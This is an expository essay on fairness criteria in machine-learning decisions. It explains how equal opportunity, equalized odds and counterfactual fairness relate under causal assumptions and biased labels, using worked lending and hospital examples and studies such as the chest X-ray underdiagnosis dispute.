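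The method requires the labelled records to be a random sample, which a hospital can arrange by choosing at random which records its doctors label. A lender has no labels for the people it refused, so its labels are not a random sample, and the method would give it a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. To get an unbiased estimate of the true positive rate, the lender would have to approve some low-scoring applicants at random and see who repays.

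When a group is too small for any of this, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends examining the decision procedure, including the features it uses and how the protected characteristic could affect the outcome. An auditor needs the same evidence to distinguish between Hardt and colleagues' scenarios, no matter how many positives the data contain.

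## The causal conditions under which equal opportunity and equalized odds agree

If two groups' ROC curves match and have no flat stretches, a lender that equalizes the true positive rates also equalizes the false positive rates. Whether the curves match depends on the causal relationships among group membership, the contents of applicants' files and the repayment label, so a causal graph can show when to expect a match. Anthis and Veitch approach the question through counterfactual fairness, a criterion about individuals.

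### Counterfactual fairness and the features that group does not affect

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed the criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A decision is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same one had their group been different. Let X stand for the features a lender uses, such as income and payment history, and X(a) for the features a person would have had as a member of group a. A decision rule f is counterfactually fair if, for every person:

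f(X(1)) = f(X(2))

Castro's law school fails this test, because the rejected applicant would have had better grades and test scores as a white man.

Nobody can observe the same person's features in both groups, so Anthis and Veitch separate out the part of the features that group does not causally affect. For example, if group affects where applicants live but not how regularly they pay their bills, postcode is an affected feature and payment history is an unaffected one. A counterfactually fair rule can depend only on unaffected features, so an analyst can study how group, label and unaffected features are connected in a causal graph instead of asking what a person's features would have been in the other group.

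D-separation is the tool for answering this question. Two variables are d-separated, given whatever the analyst conditions on, if every path between them is closed. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey et al., 2022) explains that d-separated variables are independent in every model that fits the graph, however strong or weak its arrows are.

Theorem 2 in Anthis and Veitch's paper uses this to match counterfactual fairness with three group criteria:

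- It matches demographic parity if no open path connects the unaffected features to group.
- It matches equalized odds if every path between the unaffected features and group either has a collider other than the label, or is open and runs through the label. Conditioning on the label closes the open ones.
- It matches calibration if every path between the label and group either has a collider other than the unaffected features, or is open and runs through those features.

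The equalized odds test misses one case, which an analyst has to check for separately. If the collider on a closed path affects the label, conditioning on the label opens that path, by Ashurst and colleagues' definition of d-separation.

### Measurement error, selection on label and selection on predictors

Anthis and Veitch apply the theorem to three ways in which data can be biased. A simpler lender than the earlier one illustrates each. It has 1,000 applicants from each group, and group has no effect on payment history or repayment. In each group, 500 applicants have a steady payment history, and 400 of them would repay. The other 500 have a patchy history, and 200 of them would repay. The lender approves everyone with a steady history. With complete and accurate data, it would satisfy every criterion. In each example, group 1's data are complete and accurate but group 2's are not.

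Under **measurement error**, group affects the recorded label but not the true outcome. Anthis and Veitch give the example of crime, where race may affect whether an offence is reported and prosecuted but not whether someone commits it. In the lender example, suppose a credit bureau confuses people with similar names and records the opposite of the true outcome for a quarter of group 2. The path is payment history → true outcome → recorded label ← group. The recorded label is a collider, so the path is closed and demographic parity holds. Conditioning on the label opens the path, so equalized odds fails.

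**Selection on label.** The label and group both affect who appears in the data. Anthis and Veitch give the example of laboratory results, where people with a disease are more likely to be tested, and so are richer people. At the lender, suppose half of group 2's repayers are missing from the data, whatever their payment history. This creates the path payment history → label → selection ← group. Looking only at people in the data opens the path, and conditioning on the label closes it, so equalized odds holds.

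**Selection on predictors** occurs when the features and group both affect who appears in the data, for example by influencing which customers choose a particular bank. Suppose half of group 2's steady payers bank elsewhere. Conditioning on the label does not close the path payment history → selection ← group, so equalized odds fails. Calibration holds because payment history sits on the only path between the label and group.

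| | Approved | Recorded repayers approved (true positive rate) | Recorded defaulters approved (false positive rate) | Approved applicants recorded as repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 67% | 25% | 80% |
| Group 2, measurement error | 50% | 59% | 39% | 65% |
| Group 2, selection on label | 43% | 67% | 25% | 67% |
| Group 2, selection on predictors | 33% | 50% | 14% | 80% |

Equal opportunity and equalized odds both hold under selection on label, and both fail in the other two cases.

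Anthis and Veitch tested the pattern on the Adult dataset of census data on Americans' incomes. In place of a real protected characteristic, they used two equal groups to which they assigned people at random. They changed the recorded race of most people in one group, so that group affected a feature but not income. They then created a biased dataset for each context. To build a counterfactually fair model, they took a standard model, calculated its prediction for each person as a member of each group, and averaged the two. The table shows the size of the gaps between the groups, in percentage points.

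| Criterion | Gap under measurement error | Gap under selection on label | Gap under selection on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.05 | 13.2 | 14.3 |
| Equalized odds | 9.1 | 0.2 | 7.9 |
| Calibration | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.4 |

In each column, the gap is close to zero only for the criterion that the theorem predicts. The model also did well on unbiased data. After training on data with measurement error, its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 80.3% for the standard model. Its advantage was smaller under selection on label, and the two models were almost equal under selection on predictors.

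The experiment produced a single figure for equalized odds and did not test equal opportunity separately, so the 9-point gap under measurement error could have come from people with a positive label, a negative label, or both.

### Independence given the label and independence given Y=1

In Corollary 2.1, Anthis and Veitch extend their theorem to seven more criteria, including equal opportunity. The test for equal opportunity is the equalized odds test applied only to people with a positive label. They add that this restriction may matter if causal structures differ between groups of people.

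Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds as independence of the decision and group conditional on Y, for both repayers and defaulters. Equal opportunity requires that independence only for repayers (Y=1). An ordinary causal graph, however, represents Y as a single node, with the same arrows for repayers and defaulters.

If conditioning on Y closes every path between group and the decision in the causal graph, the two are independent among both repayers and defaulters, so equal opportunity and equalized odds both hold. If a path stays open, a gap is possible in either class, and nothing in the graph suggests that it would appear in only one. When a single graph describes both classes, an analyst using it will therefore reach the same conclusion about both criteria.

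An open path allows an association but does not guarantee one, so concluding that a criterion fails requires an extra assumption. Anthis and Veitch assume faithfulness, which means that the only independences in the data are those that closed paths imply. Under faithfulness, an open path rules out equalized odds. But equalized odds fails if either class has a gap, and the gap could be confined to defaulters. To conclude that equal opportunity fails too, the analyst must assume faithfulness among the positives alone. That stronger assumption fails when a mechanism works in only one class, as it would if the credit bureau sometimes recorded group 2's repayers as defaulters but never made the opposite mistake.

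### Label shift

The cleanest case of agreement needs neither faithfulness nor counterfactual fairness. Under label shift, the groups have different base rates, but people with the same label have the same distribution of features in each group:

P(X | Y, A) = P(X | Y)

This follows from the graph group → label → features. Let s(X) be any score that the lender calculates from the features alone, and let t be any cutoff. Since the features of repayers have the same distribution in both groups, so does their score:

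P(s(X) > t | Y=1, A=1) = P(s(X) > t | Y=1, A=2)

The same equation holds for defaulters (Y=0). Each cutoff therefore gives both groups the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, which Hardt and colleagues call identical ROC curves. The proof does not require the score to be accurate.

A lender can usually predict better by taking group into account, because the base rates differ. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an applicant with features x repays are:

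odds of repaying = base-rate odds of the applicant's group × L(x)

Here L(x) is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the features x are among repayers than among defaulters. Under label shift, L(x) is the same function in both groups. The best group-aware score therefore ranks applicants within each group by L(x), and only the multiplier on L(x) differs between groups.

Suppose the base rates are 80% for group 1 and 50% for group 2, as in the original example, so the base-rate odds are 4 and 1. If the lender requires everyone to have at least a two-thirds chance of repayment, or odds of 2, group 1 applicants need a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and group 2 applicants need 2, so the error rates differ. If the lender instead sets cutoffs of 80% for group 1 and 50% for group 2, everyone needs a likelihood ratio of 1, and both error rates are equal across the groups.

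L(x) depends on features alone, so its ROC curves are identical across groups. The group-aware score also has the same curve in each group, but it reaches each point at a different cutoff. If the lender chooses cutoffs that equalize true positive rates, false positive rates are therefore equal too. The exception for flat stretches hardly matters here, because when people are ranked by likelihood ratio, the curve is flat only among applicants whose features no repayer has, and by then the true positive rate is already 100%.

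Separate cutoffs are essential to this result. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions under which the best group-aware rule satisfies equal opportunity at every shared cutoff, for a single feature with a bell-shaped distribution in each group and label class. One necessary condition is equal base rates, which label shift rules out. When all the conditions hold, the rule also satisfies equalized odds and demographic parity.

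When a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity also satisfies equalized odds, the gap in approval rates between groups cannot exceed the gap in base rates, because it equals the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. Ashurst and colleagues prove a general version of this. Equal opportunity alone sets no such limit. A lender that approves 90% of repayers in both groups, 90% of group 1's defaulters and none of group 2's approves 90% of group 1 and 45% of group 2, a gap of 45 percentage points, although the base rates differ by only 30.

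Base rates can also change over time. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, assume that each group's base rate changes but the distribution of features among its members with a given label does not. They prove that each group's ROC curve then stays the same, so a rule that satisfies equal opportunity or equalized odds continues to do so.

Suppose a recession cuts group 2's base rate from 50% to 40% after the original lender has lowered that group's cutoff. The true positive rate remains 90% and the false positive rate remains 45%, but the approval rate falls from 67.5% to 63%, and the share of approved applicants who repay falls from 66.7% to 57.1%. The lender still satisfies equal opportunity and violates equalized odds, as it did before the recession, so stable curves do not make the two criteria agree.

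### Other ways in which groups differ

Pfohl and colleagues compare label shift with five other patterns. In the first three rows of the table, the features affect the label, as when income affects repayment. In the last three, the label affects the features, as when a disease causes symptoms. The last two columns show what each graph guarantees for the best score based only on the features.

| Pattern | What differs between groups | Calibration | Equalized odds at every common cutoff |
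|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of features | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift | The chance of a positive label for people with the same features | No | No |
| Covariate and outcome shift | Both of these | No | No |
| Label shift | The base rate | No | Yes |
| Presentation shift | The features of people with the same label | No | No |
| Label and presentation shift | Both of these | No | No |

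If the best score also uses group, calibration holds in all six patterns and none of them guarantees equalized odds.

"No" means only that the graph does not guarantee matching ROC curves. In Hardt and colleagues' wealth scenario, a case of covariate shift, the curves match because the numbers were chosen to make them match. In every row except label shift, a lender should generally expect groups to have different curves. It can still find cutoffs that give equal true positive rates, but the false positive rates will usually differ.

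Presentation shift is a particular concern because it can occur even when base rates are equal. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, but repayers in group 2 have shorter credit records because fewer of them use banks. Repayers in group 2 then look more like defaulters, and a score based on credit records separates repayers from defaulters less well in that group.

Label shift is more plausible in medicine than in lending. A disease can cause the symptoms a doctor sees, and those symptoms may be much the same in every group. Repayment happens after the lender has read the applicant's file, so it cannot cause what is in the file. At best, some underlying reliability causes both repayment and the file's contents. If repayment reflects that reliability imperfectly, because some reliable people lose their jobs and some unreliable ones get lucky, conditioning on repayment does not fully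 block the path from group through reliability to the file.

Pfohl and colleagues describe a check for label shift. The auditor reweights the whole population to have the same share of positives as one group, then compares how well a features-only score performs in the reweighted population and in that group. If the remaining gap is too large to be chance, the auditor can reject label shift. In their simulations, matching the labels removed the gaps only under label shift, where the base rates were 50% in one group and 10% in the other, and only when the score did not use group membership.

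The check has to cover every feature in the score. If the file records an applicant's home language, and that language reveals the applicant's group, repayers in the two groups no longer have the same features. Dropping the group variable then achieves little, because the model can infer group from language.

Selection can also mislead the auditor. Under label shift, any score based only on features has equal error rates across groups in the full population, however the lender trained it. But if features and group both influence who enters the data, the rates in the data can still differ.

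### Faithfulness and purely spurious association

Anthis and Veitch's theorem covers more graphs than label shift does, but it depends on stronger assumptions, including faithfulness. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) recount the common defence that variables connected by an open path can be independent only if effects cancel exactly, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. But they add that some effects exist precisely to balance others, for example in biology or public policy.

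When a lender uses a fairness tool to lower the cutoff for group 2 until the true positive rates match, it deliberately uses one effect of group to cancel another. The rates are then equal because of the chosen cutoff, so they are little evidence about the causal graph. This is a problem for Anthis and Veitch's suggestion that developers could use tools for group criteria to enforce counterfactual fairness, because those tools can create the cancellations that faithfulness rules out.

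The theorem also assumes that the association between label and group is "purely spurious", meaning that once the lender knows an applicant's group and unaffected features, the rest of the file contains no further information about the label. Suppose employers discriminate against group 2, which lowers its members' incomes, and lower incomes make repayment harder. Income is then an affected feature that helps to predict repayment, and the assumption fails. Anthis and Veitch list the assumption as a limitation and hope that later work will relax it.

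Under label shift, a score can have equal error rates across groups without being counterfactually fair. If group affects repayment, and reliability in repaying affects every feature in the file, then group affects every feature too. A counterfactually fair lender would have to ignore the file and treat all applicants alike. If group and repayment are instead associated only because of who entered the data, group affects nothing in the file, and any features-only score is counterfactually fair. Both cases can produce the same data on group, features and labels. A features-only score has equal error rates across groups in both, so an auditor can know that equal opportunity brings equalized odds without settling whether the score is counterfactually fair.

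### What a different race would mean

Which features count as unaffected depends on what an analyst imagines changing. Anthis and Veitch describe Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant whom a court rates as high-risk. If Bob were white, he might have had white parents, or white grandparents as well. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in a mostly white one. Anthis and Veitch say the literature has no settled answer, and they do not offer one.

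Any rule that ignores race is counterfactually fair if race changes only at the moment of decision, as in the *Bostock* test, because nothing else in the file changes. But if race changes from birth, income, schooling and address may all change too, leaving few features that a counterfactually fair rule can use.

Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their formal analysis for this reason. A child's race at birth is correlated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood, and it is unclear whether a counterfactual should correct for these. Some philosophers regard them as part of what race is. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), Silva, one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, rejects the further conclusion that race cannot be a cause because it has many components. He defends causal claims about race in general,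 but an auditor would still have to specify which version of Bob the comparison uses.

### Whether a group criterion can certify counterfactual fairness

Anthis and Veitch describe the criteria as "equivalent" in the right causal context. Their proof starts from a rule that uses only unaffected features and shows which group criteria it meets, but does not show that a rule meeting one of those criteria must be counterfactually fair.

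The same dispute had arisen over demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactually fair algorithms satisfy demographic parity, and that trivial changes make any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva accepts the first claim for simple causal graphs, where group affects the features and no other variable affects both, but rejects the second.

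In his counterexample, one feature has a bell-shaped distribution in each group, and a person's score is the number of standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. For someone one standard deviation above their group's average, the score they would have had in the other group depends on the correlation between their actual feature and the one they would have had there. If the correlation is 1, their score would be the same, but if it is 0.5, they would have only about a 28% chance of scoring as high. We cannot learn this correlation from data, because nobody belongs to both groups.

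Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, make the same point with yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a lender approves half of each group. Every applicant might get the same decision in either group. Or switching any applicant's group might reverse the decision, with half of applicants approved only as members of group 1 and the other half only as members of group 2. The approval rates are the same in both cases.

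Their calculation gives a narrower range for equal opportunity. If the lender refuses 10% of repayers in each group, and group does not affect who repays, the share of repayers whose decision depends on their group could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

Equal error rates are therefore weak evidence of counterfactual fairness, but unequal ones can be strong evidence against it. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) applies this reasoning to demographic parity in university admissions. If nothing affects both the applicants' sex and the other variables, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, so a gap in admission rates between the sexes that chance cannot explain rules out both. Under selection on label, a gap in false negative rates would also count against counterfactual fairness, provided the causal graph is right.

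Fawkes and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether the causal graph is right. Most models in this literature imply ignorability, a condition familiar from randomized trials. For a law school, it means that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have looked just like the women who applied. This was not true in the 1950s, when many of those men would never have gone to college had they been women. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a rule that is counterfactually fair according to such a model satisfies demographic parity in the data the model was fitted to. They argue that if the model is wrong, the rule achieves only demographic parity.

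They also found a test that some datasets fail. In the Adult data, if the usual kind of model gave the right counterfactuals for sex, no woman could have had more than about a 48% chance of inclusion, whatever her record. But the dataset included everyone in the census sample who worked and earned more than a small amount, so women who met those criteria were certain to be in it. This objection doesn't apply to Anthis and Veitch's experiment because its groups were simulated, but it would apply to a study of men and women in the same data.

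Silva praises this work on selection but disputes an example in it, in which a student whose disability halves their study time still earns average grades. Fawkes and colleagues argue that a counterfactually fair rule would treat this exceptional student as an average student without the disability. Silva replies that if the disability never improves anyone's grades, the student would have done at least as well without it. A rule that gives credit for both the actual and the counterfactual grades ranks the student at least as high as a non-disabled student with the same actual grades.

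### Direct, indirect and spurious parts of an error rate gap

An auditor who finds a gap in false negative rates may care more about what causes the gap than about whether the rule is counterfactually fair. In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) split the gap into three parts. Their example is COMPAS, and they look at defendants who would not reoffend. If these defendants are the positives, wrongly rating one as higher-risk is a false negative.

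- The direct part comes from the rule's own use of race. Take a white defendant who would not reoffend, change only the race that the rule receives, and keep prior convictions and age as they are.
- The indirect part comes from features that race affects. Keep the race that the rule receives, but give the defendant the prior convictions they would have had as a Black defendant who would not reoffend.
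- The spurious part comes from characteristics that race does not affect but that are associated with it, such as age. Treat Black and white defendants who would not reoffend as if all were white, and see what difference remains.

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that, with the signs set correctly, the parts add up to the whole gap for any rule and any causal model.

The same gap in error rates can have different causes. They imagine a population in which race, prior convictions and a demographic trait always coincide. One rule uses only race, another only prior convictions and a third only the trait. All three wrongly flag every non-reoffender in one group and none in the other, but only the first discriminates directly.

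One of their simulations shows what can go wrong when a developer aims at the total gap. A standard model wrongly flagged the disadvantaged group 47.6 percentage points less often than the other group, even though the direct part of the gap worked against the disadvantaged group by 38.1 points. A second model, constrained to halve the total gap, did so at the same accuracy (90.4%), but its direct part grew to 62.0 points. That 23.9-point increase accounts for essentially the whole reduction, so the model moved closer to equal error rates by counting group membership more heavily against the disadvantaged group. A third model halved all three parts and reached the same total gap with an accuracy of 90.1%.

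Estimating the parts requires a causal graph, and sometimes a graph is not enough. On the real COMPAS data, Zhang and Bareinboim could not estimate the direct part for models that used prior convictions, because they did not know enough about how prior convictions and reoffending are related. They removed prior convictions and trained a model with almost no direct part. Its accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 74.6% for an unconstrained model that used prior convictions.

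The formula applies within one label class at a time, so an auditor can break down the gap among non-reoffenders and the gap among reoffenders separately. A rule might use race against people in one class but have little or no direct effect in the other. This could happen if the rule used race only for people with few prior convictions, and nearly all of those people did not reoffend. The two gaps would then have different causes, and closing one could leave the other unchanged.

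## When checking only people with a positive label changes the verdict

An auditor compares decisions with recorded labels, which can be accurate in one label class but wrong or missing in the other. Checking only the positives can then give a different verdict from checking both classes. The right verdict depends on how the labels were recorded.

### One referral rule and four sets of records

A hypothetical hospital uses a rule to decide which patients a specialist will examine. Ill patients count as positives because they have a claim to the examination. The hospital has 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and half of each group is ill. The rule refers 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients in each group, so it satisfies equalized odds. An auditor sees only the hospital's records, which are accurate for group 1.

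In the missed-diagnosis case, doctors overlook illness in a random half of group 2's ill patients and record them as healthy. The records show 250 ill patients, of whom the rule referred 200, so the true positive rate is still 80%. They also show 750 healthy patients, of whom the rule referred 300, so the false positive rate appears to be 40%, twice group 1's. But 200 of those 300 are ill people whom the doctors missed.

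When doctors falsely diagnose a quarter of group 2's healthy patients as ill, the records list 625 ill patients. The rule referred 425 (68%) of them. It also referred 75 (20%) of the 375 patients still recorded as healthy.

In the scenario with absent mild cases, the doctors make no mistakes, but the auditor has records only for patients who returned for a second visit. Half of the ill patients in each group are severely ill, and the rule refers 90% of them. The other half are mildly ill, and the rule refers 50% of them, so the true positive rate is 70% in both groups. Only half of group 2's mildly ill patients return, while all other patients do. The records for group 2 therefore contain 250 severe cases and 125 mild ones, and its true positive rate appears to be 77%.

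If the difference is real, the records are accurate, but healthy people in group 2 look more like ill people, perhaps because more of them have scars from old infections. The rule refers 200 of group 2's 250 ill patients and 300 of its 750 healthy ones.

Each cell in the table gives group 1's rate and then group 2's.

| Records | Actual true positive rates | Recorded true positive rates | Actual false positive rates | Recorded false positive rates |
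|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed diagnoses | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 40% |
| False diagnoses | 80%, 80% | 80%, 68% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| Absent mild cases | 70%, 70% | 70%, 77% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| Real difference | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 40% | 20%, 40% |

An auditor who checks only the recorded positives judges equal opportunity correctly in the scenarios with missed diagnoses and a real difference. In the scenarios with false diagnoses and absent mild cases, the same auditor reports a gap that doesn't exist, and checking the recorded negatives would have given the right answer.

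Missed diagnoses and the real difference produce identical records, so an auditor can't tell them apart from data on groups, labels and decisions. The rule fails equalized odds in both cases, but only one of the failures is real. The hospital could find out which case it is in by re-examining some of the 300 group 2 patients whom the rule referred and the doctors recorded as healthy. Out of 30 chosen at random, about 20 would be ill if the doctors had missed diagnoses, and none would be if the difference were real.

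### Why the recorded true positive rate can survive bad labels

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give the formula behind these figures. If doctors' mistakes fall at random within each label class, then in each group:

recorded true positive rate = q × true positive rate + (1 − q) × false positive rate

Here q is the share of recorded positives who really are positive. For false diagnoses, q is 500 out of 625, or 0.8, so the formula gives 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. For missed diagnoses, q is 1 because everyone recorded as ill is ill, so the recorded rate equals the actual rate. The recorded false positive rate works the same way. With missed diagnoses, two thirds of the 750 recorded negatives are healthy, so the rate is 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 80% = 40%.

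The check on recorded positives is therefore reliable under two conditions:

- The positive class is uncontaminated, so nobody in it is really a negative.
- Among the positives in a group, the chance of getting into the records as a positive does not depend on the features that the rule uses.

The chance that doctors miss a case may depend on group. They could miss half the cases in group 2 and none in group 1 without distorting the comparison, though the auditor would have only half of group 2's true cases to check.

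In the earlier lending example, which followed Anthis and Veitch, both error rates changed because the credit bureau made mistakes in both directions.

In practice, the condition about features is harder to meet. Doctors are more likely to miss a faint shadow on an X-ray than a large one, and the rule probably misses the faint ones too. If doctors record half of group 2's mild cases as healthy, instead of half of all its ill patients, the recorded true positive rate rises to 77%, the same as when mild cases are absent. The recorded false positive rate also rises, to 26%, because the people recorded as healthy now include some who are mildly ill.

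### When biased records can still teach the best rule

So far the rule has been fixed, and only the auditor has used the records. Usually a developer also trains the rule on the same records. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether a fairness constraint can stop a model from learning the bias. They focus on accuracy, so their result also matters to a decision-maker who does not care about fairness.

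Suppose the hospital trains a model on the records with missed diagnoses. The features show only whether a patient looks ill. In each group, 500 patients look ill, 400 of whom are ill, and 500 look healthy, 100 of whom are ill. The best rule is to refer everyone who looks ill. The table shows how many mistakes several rules appear to make according to the hospital's records.

| Rule | Apparent mistakes, group 1 | Apparent mistakes, group 2 | Total |
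|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone who looks ill | 200 | 350 | 550 |
| Refer those who look ill in group 1, and nobody in group 2 | 200 | 250 | 450 |
| Refer nobody | 500 | 250 | 750 |
| Refer everyone | 500 | 750 | 1,250 |

Without a constraint, the model stops referring patients in group 2. Of the group 2 patients who look ill, 200 are recorded as ill and 300 as healthy, so referring none of them appears to produce fewer mistakes. In reality, this rule makes 700 mistakes, while the best rule makes 400.

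Equal opportunity, measured on the same faulty records, excludes that rule because the true positive rates would be 80% and zero. A model with a rate of zero in group 2 would also need a rate of zero in group 1, and because group 1's records are accurate, that would add many mistakes. Among the remaining rules, the best one also has the fewest mistakes when measured on the faulty records.

Blum and Stangl prove that this works whenever two inequalities hold:

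(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η) × β₊ × (1 − 2ν) − η × β₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η) × β₋ − η × β₊ × (1 − 2ν)] > 0

Here r is group 2's share of the population and η is the best rule's error rate. The data include a share β₊ of group 2's positives and a share β₋ of its negatives, and ν is the share of the included positives that are labeled negative. In the hospital example, r is 0.5, η is 0.2, β₊ and β₋ are both 1, and ν is 0.5, so the left-hand sides are 0.2 and 0.7. Referring nobody looks best if the first inequality fails, and referring everybody looks best if the second fails.

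The constraint works because group 1 anchors the model. If the example's other figures stay the same, the first inequality fails once group 2 makes up three quarters of the patients. If group 2 is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, both inequalities hold as long as some of group 2's positives remain in the data with the correct label.

Equalized odds does not have this property when positives get the wrong label. On the faulty records, the best rule has false positive rates of 20% and 40%, so a developer who insisted on equalized odds would reject it. If group 2's positives are instead missing at random, the remaining labels in both classes are correct, and Blum and Stangl show that equalized odds then works under the same condition as equal opportunity. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, published in 2022,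 built a case study on this second result. In its version, the best classifier is among those with the lowest error on the biased data, so others may tie with it.

Another remedy is to reweight the records, counting each recorded positive in group 2 more heavily until group 2's base rate matches group 1's. Blum and Stangl show that this also recovers the best rule if positives are only missing or only mislabelled. It can fail when both classes are affected. Suppose 300 of group 2's 1,200 people are positives, the data lose two thirds of the negatives, and half of the positives get a negative label. The records then show 150 positives among 600 people, which is still a quarter, so the developer sees nothing to correct. But among the people who should be approved, recorded positives and negatives are equally common.

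Sharma and Deshpande strengthened the theorem by proving that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, and that the best rule's errors need not be spread evenly over people, provided each person's label agrees with the rule more often than not. They also found exact conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best rule. Blum and Stangl had given an example in which it failed.

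All these results require that the best rule actually satisfy equal opportunity, which Blum and Stangl ensure by assuming that the groups have equal base rates. They concede that base rates may not be equal in every setting, but point to crimes for which police arrest different groups at very different rates even though the groups commit them at similar rates. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and mistakes that do not depend on features. If the data included false diagnoses or lacked mild cases, the best rule would appear to violate equal opportunity, and a hospital that applied the constraint would be led away from that rule.

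### Injecting bias into seven datasets

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how much each kind of bias affects models with no fairness constraint. In five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images, they corrupted the disadvantaged group's training records and measured the gap in true positive rates on unaltered test records. They repeated each experiment ten times.

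In one series, they deleted members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, up to the whole group. In another, they changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. The table shows the average gap in percentage points.

| Dataset and characteristic | No added bias | Whole group deleted | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
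| Adult (income), marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime (local crime rates), ethnicity | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Deleting the whole group raised the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two rows, Adult by sex and the chest X-rays. What the models learned from one group mostly carried over to the other. Relabelling did far more damage than deletion. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have paid too much attention to how many people from each group are in the training data and too little to whether their labels are right.

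When 20% of the positives were relabelled, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data gave a smaller gap than keeping it in for six of the eight rows. In five of those six, the difference was smaller than the usual variation between runs, so these results only weakly support dropping a group whose labels are suspect.

The effect of bad labels depended on proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict the protected characteristic from the other features, and scored it by the area under its ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.998 for sex in the chest X-rays and 0.93 for sex in Adult, but only 0.69 for race in COMPAS and 0.68 for ethnicity in Folktables. With strong proxies, a model can learn to predict too few positives for one group alone. When proxies are weak, the false labels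 lower the true positive rate of both groups, and the advantaged group's rate did fall in COMPAS, Folktables and German credit. The gaps in those rows are therefore small partly because both groups were harmed, which a measure of equality doesn't capture.

A real auditor does not have an untouched test set. However, these experiments relabelled positives at random, so the remaining recorded positives would have shown about the same gap, unless every positive had lost its label. The "unbiased" test sets are also only unmodified samples of the original data, which in COMPAS records arrests rather than offences.

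### The dispute over chest X-rays

The best-known argument about a gap of this kind concerns models that read chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used three public datasets from hospitals in Boston and Stanford and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 707,626 images of 129,819 patients in total. They trained a neural network on each dataset and on all three combined, using only the images as input.

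They focused on the label "no finding", which means the X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labels "no finding". They code "no finding" as 1 and so call this a false positive rate, but it is the false negative rate if ill patients are the positives.

In the Boston data, the only set that records race and insurance, the model missed illness more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people with Medicaid, the public insurance for low earners. It often missed illness even more in patients who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women compared with white women. In the NIH data, the model missed illness most often in men and people over 80, but that hospital admits only patients whose illness its institutes are studying, and few of its test images show people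 over 80.

The groups with more missed illness also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random noise would not produce this pattern, and that the models were selectively classifying underserved patients as healthy.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study could not establish this. Part of their critique was that patient groups differ in how often they have the label "no finding". In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had this label, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had used one cutoff for everybody, which Bernhardt and colleagues expected to give different error rates when groups differ this much. Young patients are more often healthy, so a model tends to predict "no finding" for them when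 the evidence is unclear. It then misses more illness in young patients and raises fewer false alarms.

This explanation fits the pattern in the error rates as well as bias does. It also requires the score to carry information about group, because otherwise a difference in disease rates would leave the error rates equal. X-ray models do pick up such information, as Ceccon and colleagues showed by predicting patients' sex almost perfectly. But there is some evidence against the explanation. In *CheXclusion*, an earlier study of the same three datasets, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) found no significant correlation between a group's gap in true positive rate and its share of the disease burden.

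The rest of the critique concerns the labels. If doctors underdiagnose some groups, similar images carry the label "disease" in one group and "no finding" in another. Changing the cutoff can't fix this, and Bernhardt and colleagues think the best remedy, and perhaps the only one, is for experts to relabel the images. The test images came from the same hospitals as the training images, so they would contain the same mistakes, which could make an unfair model look fair or a fair one look unfair.

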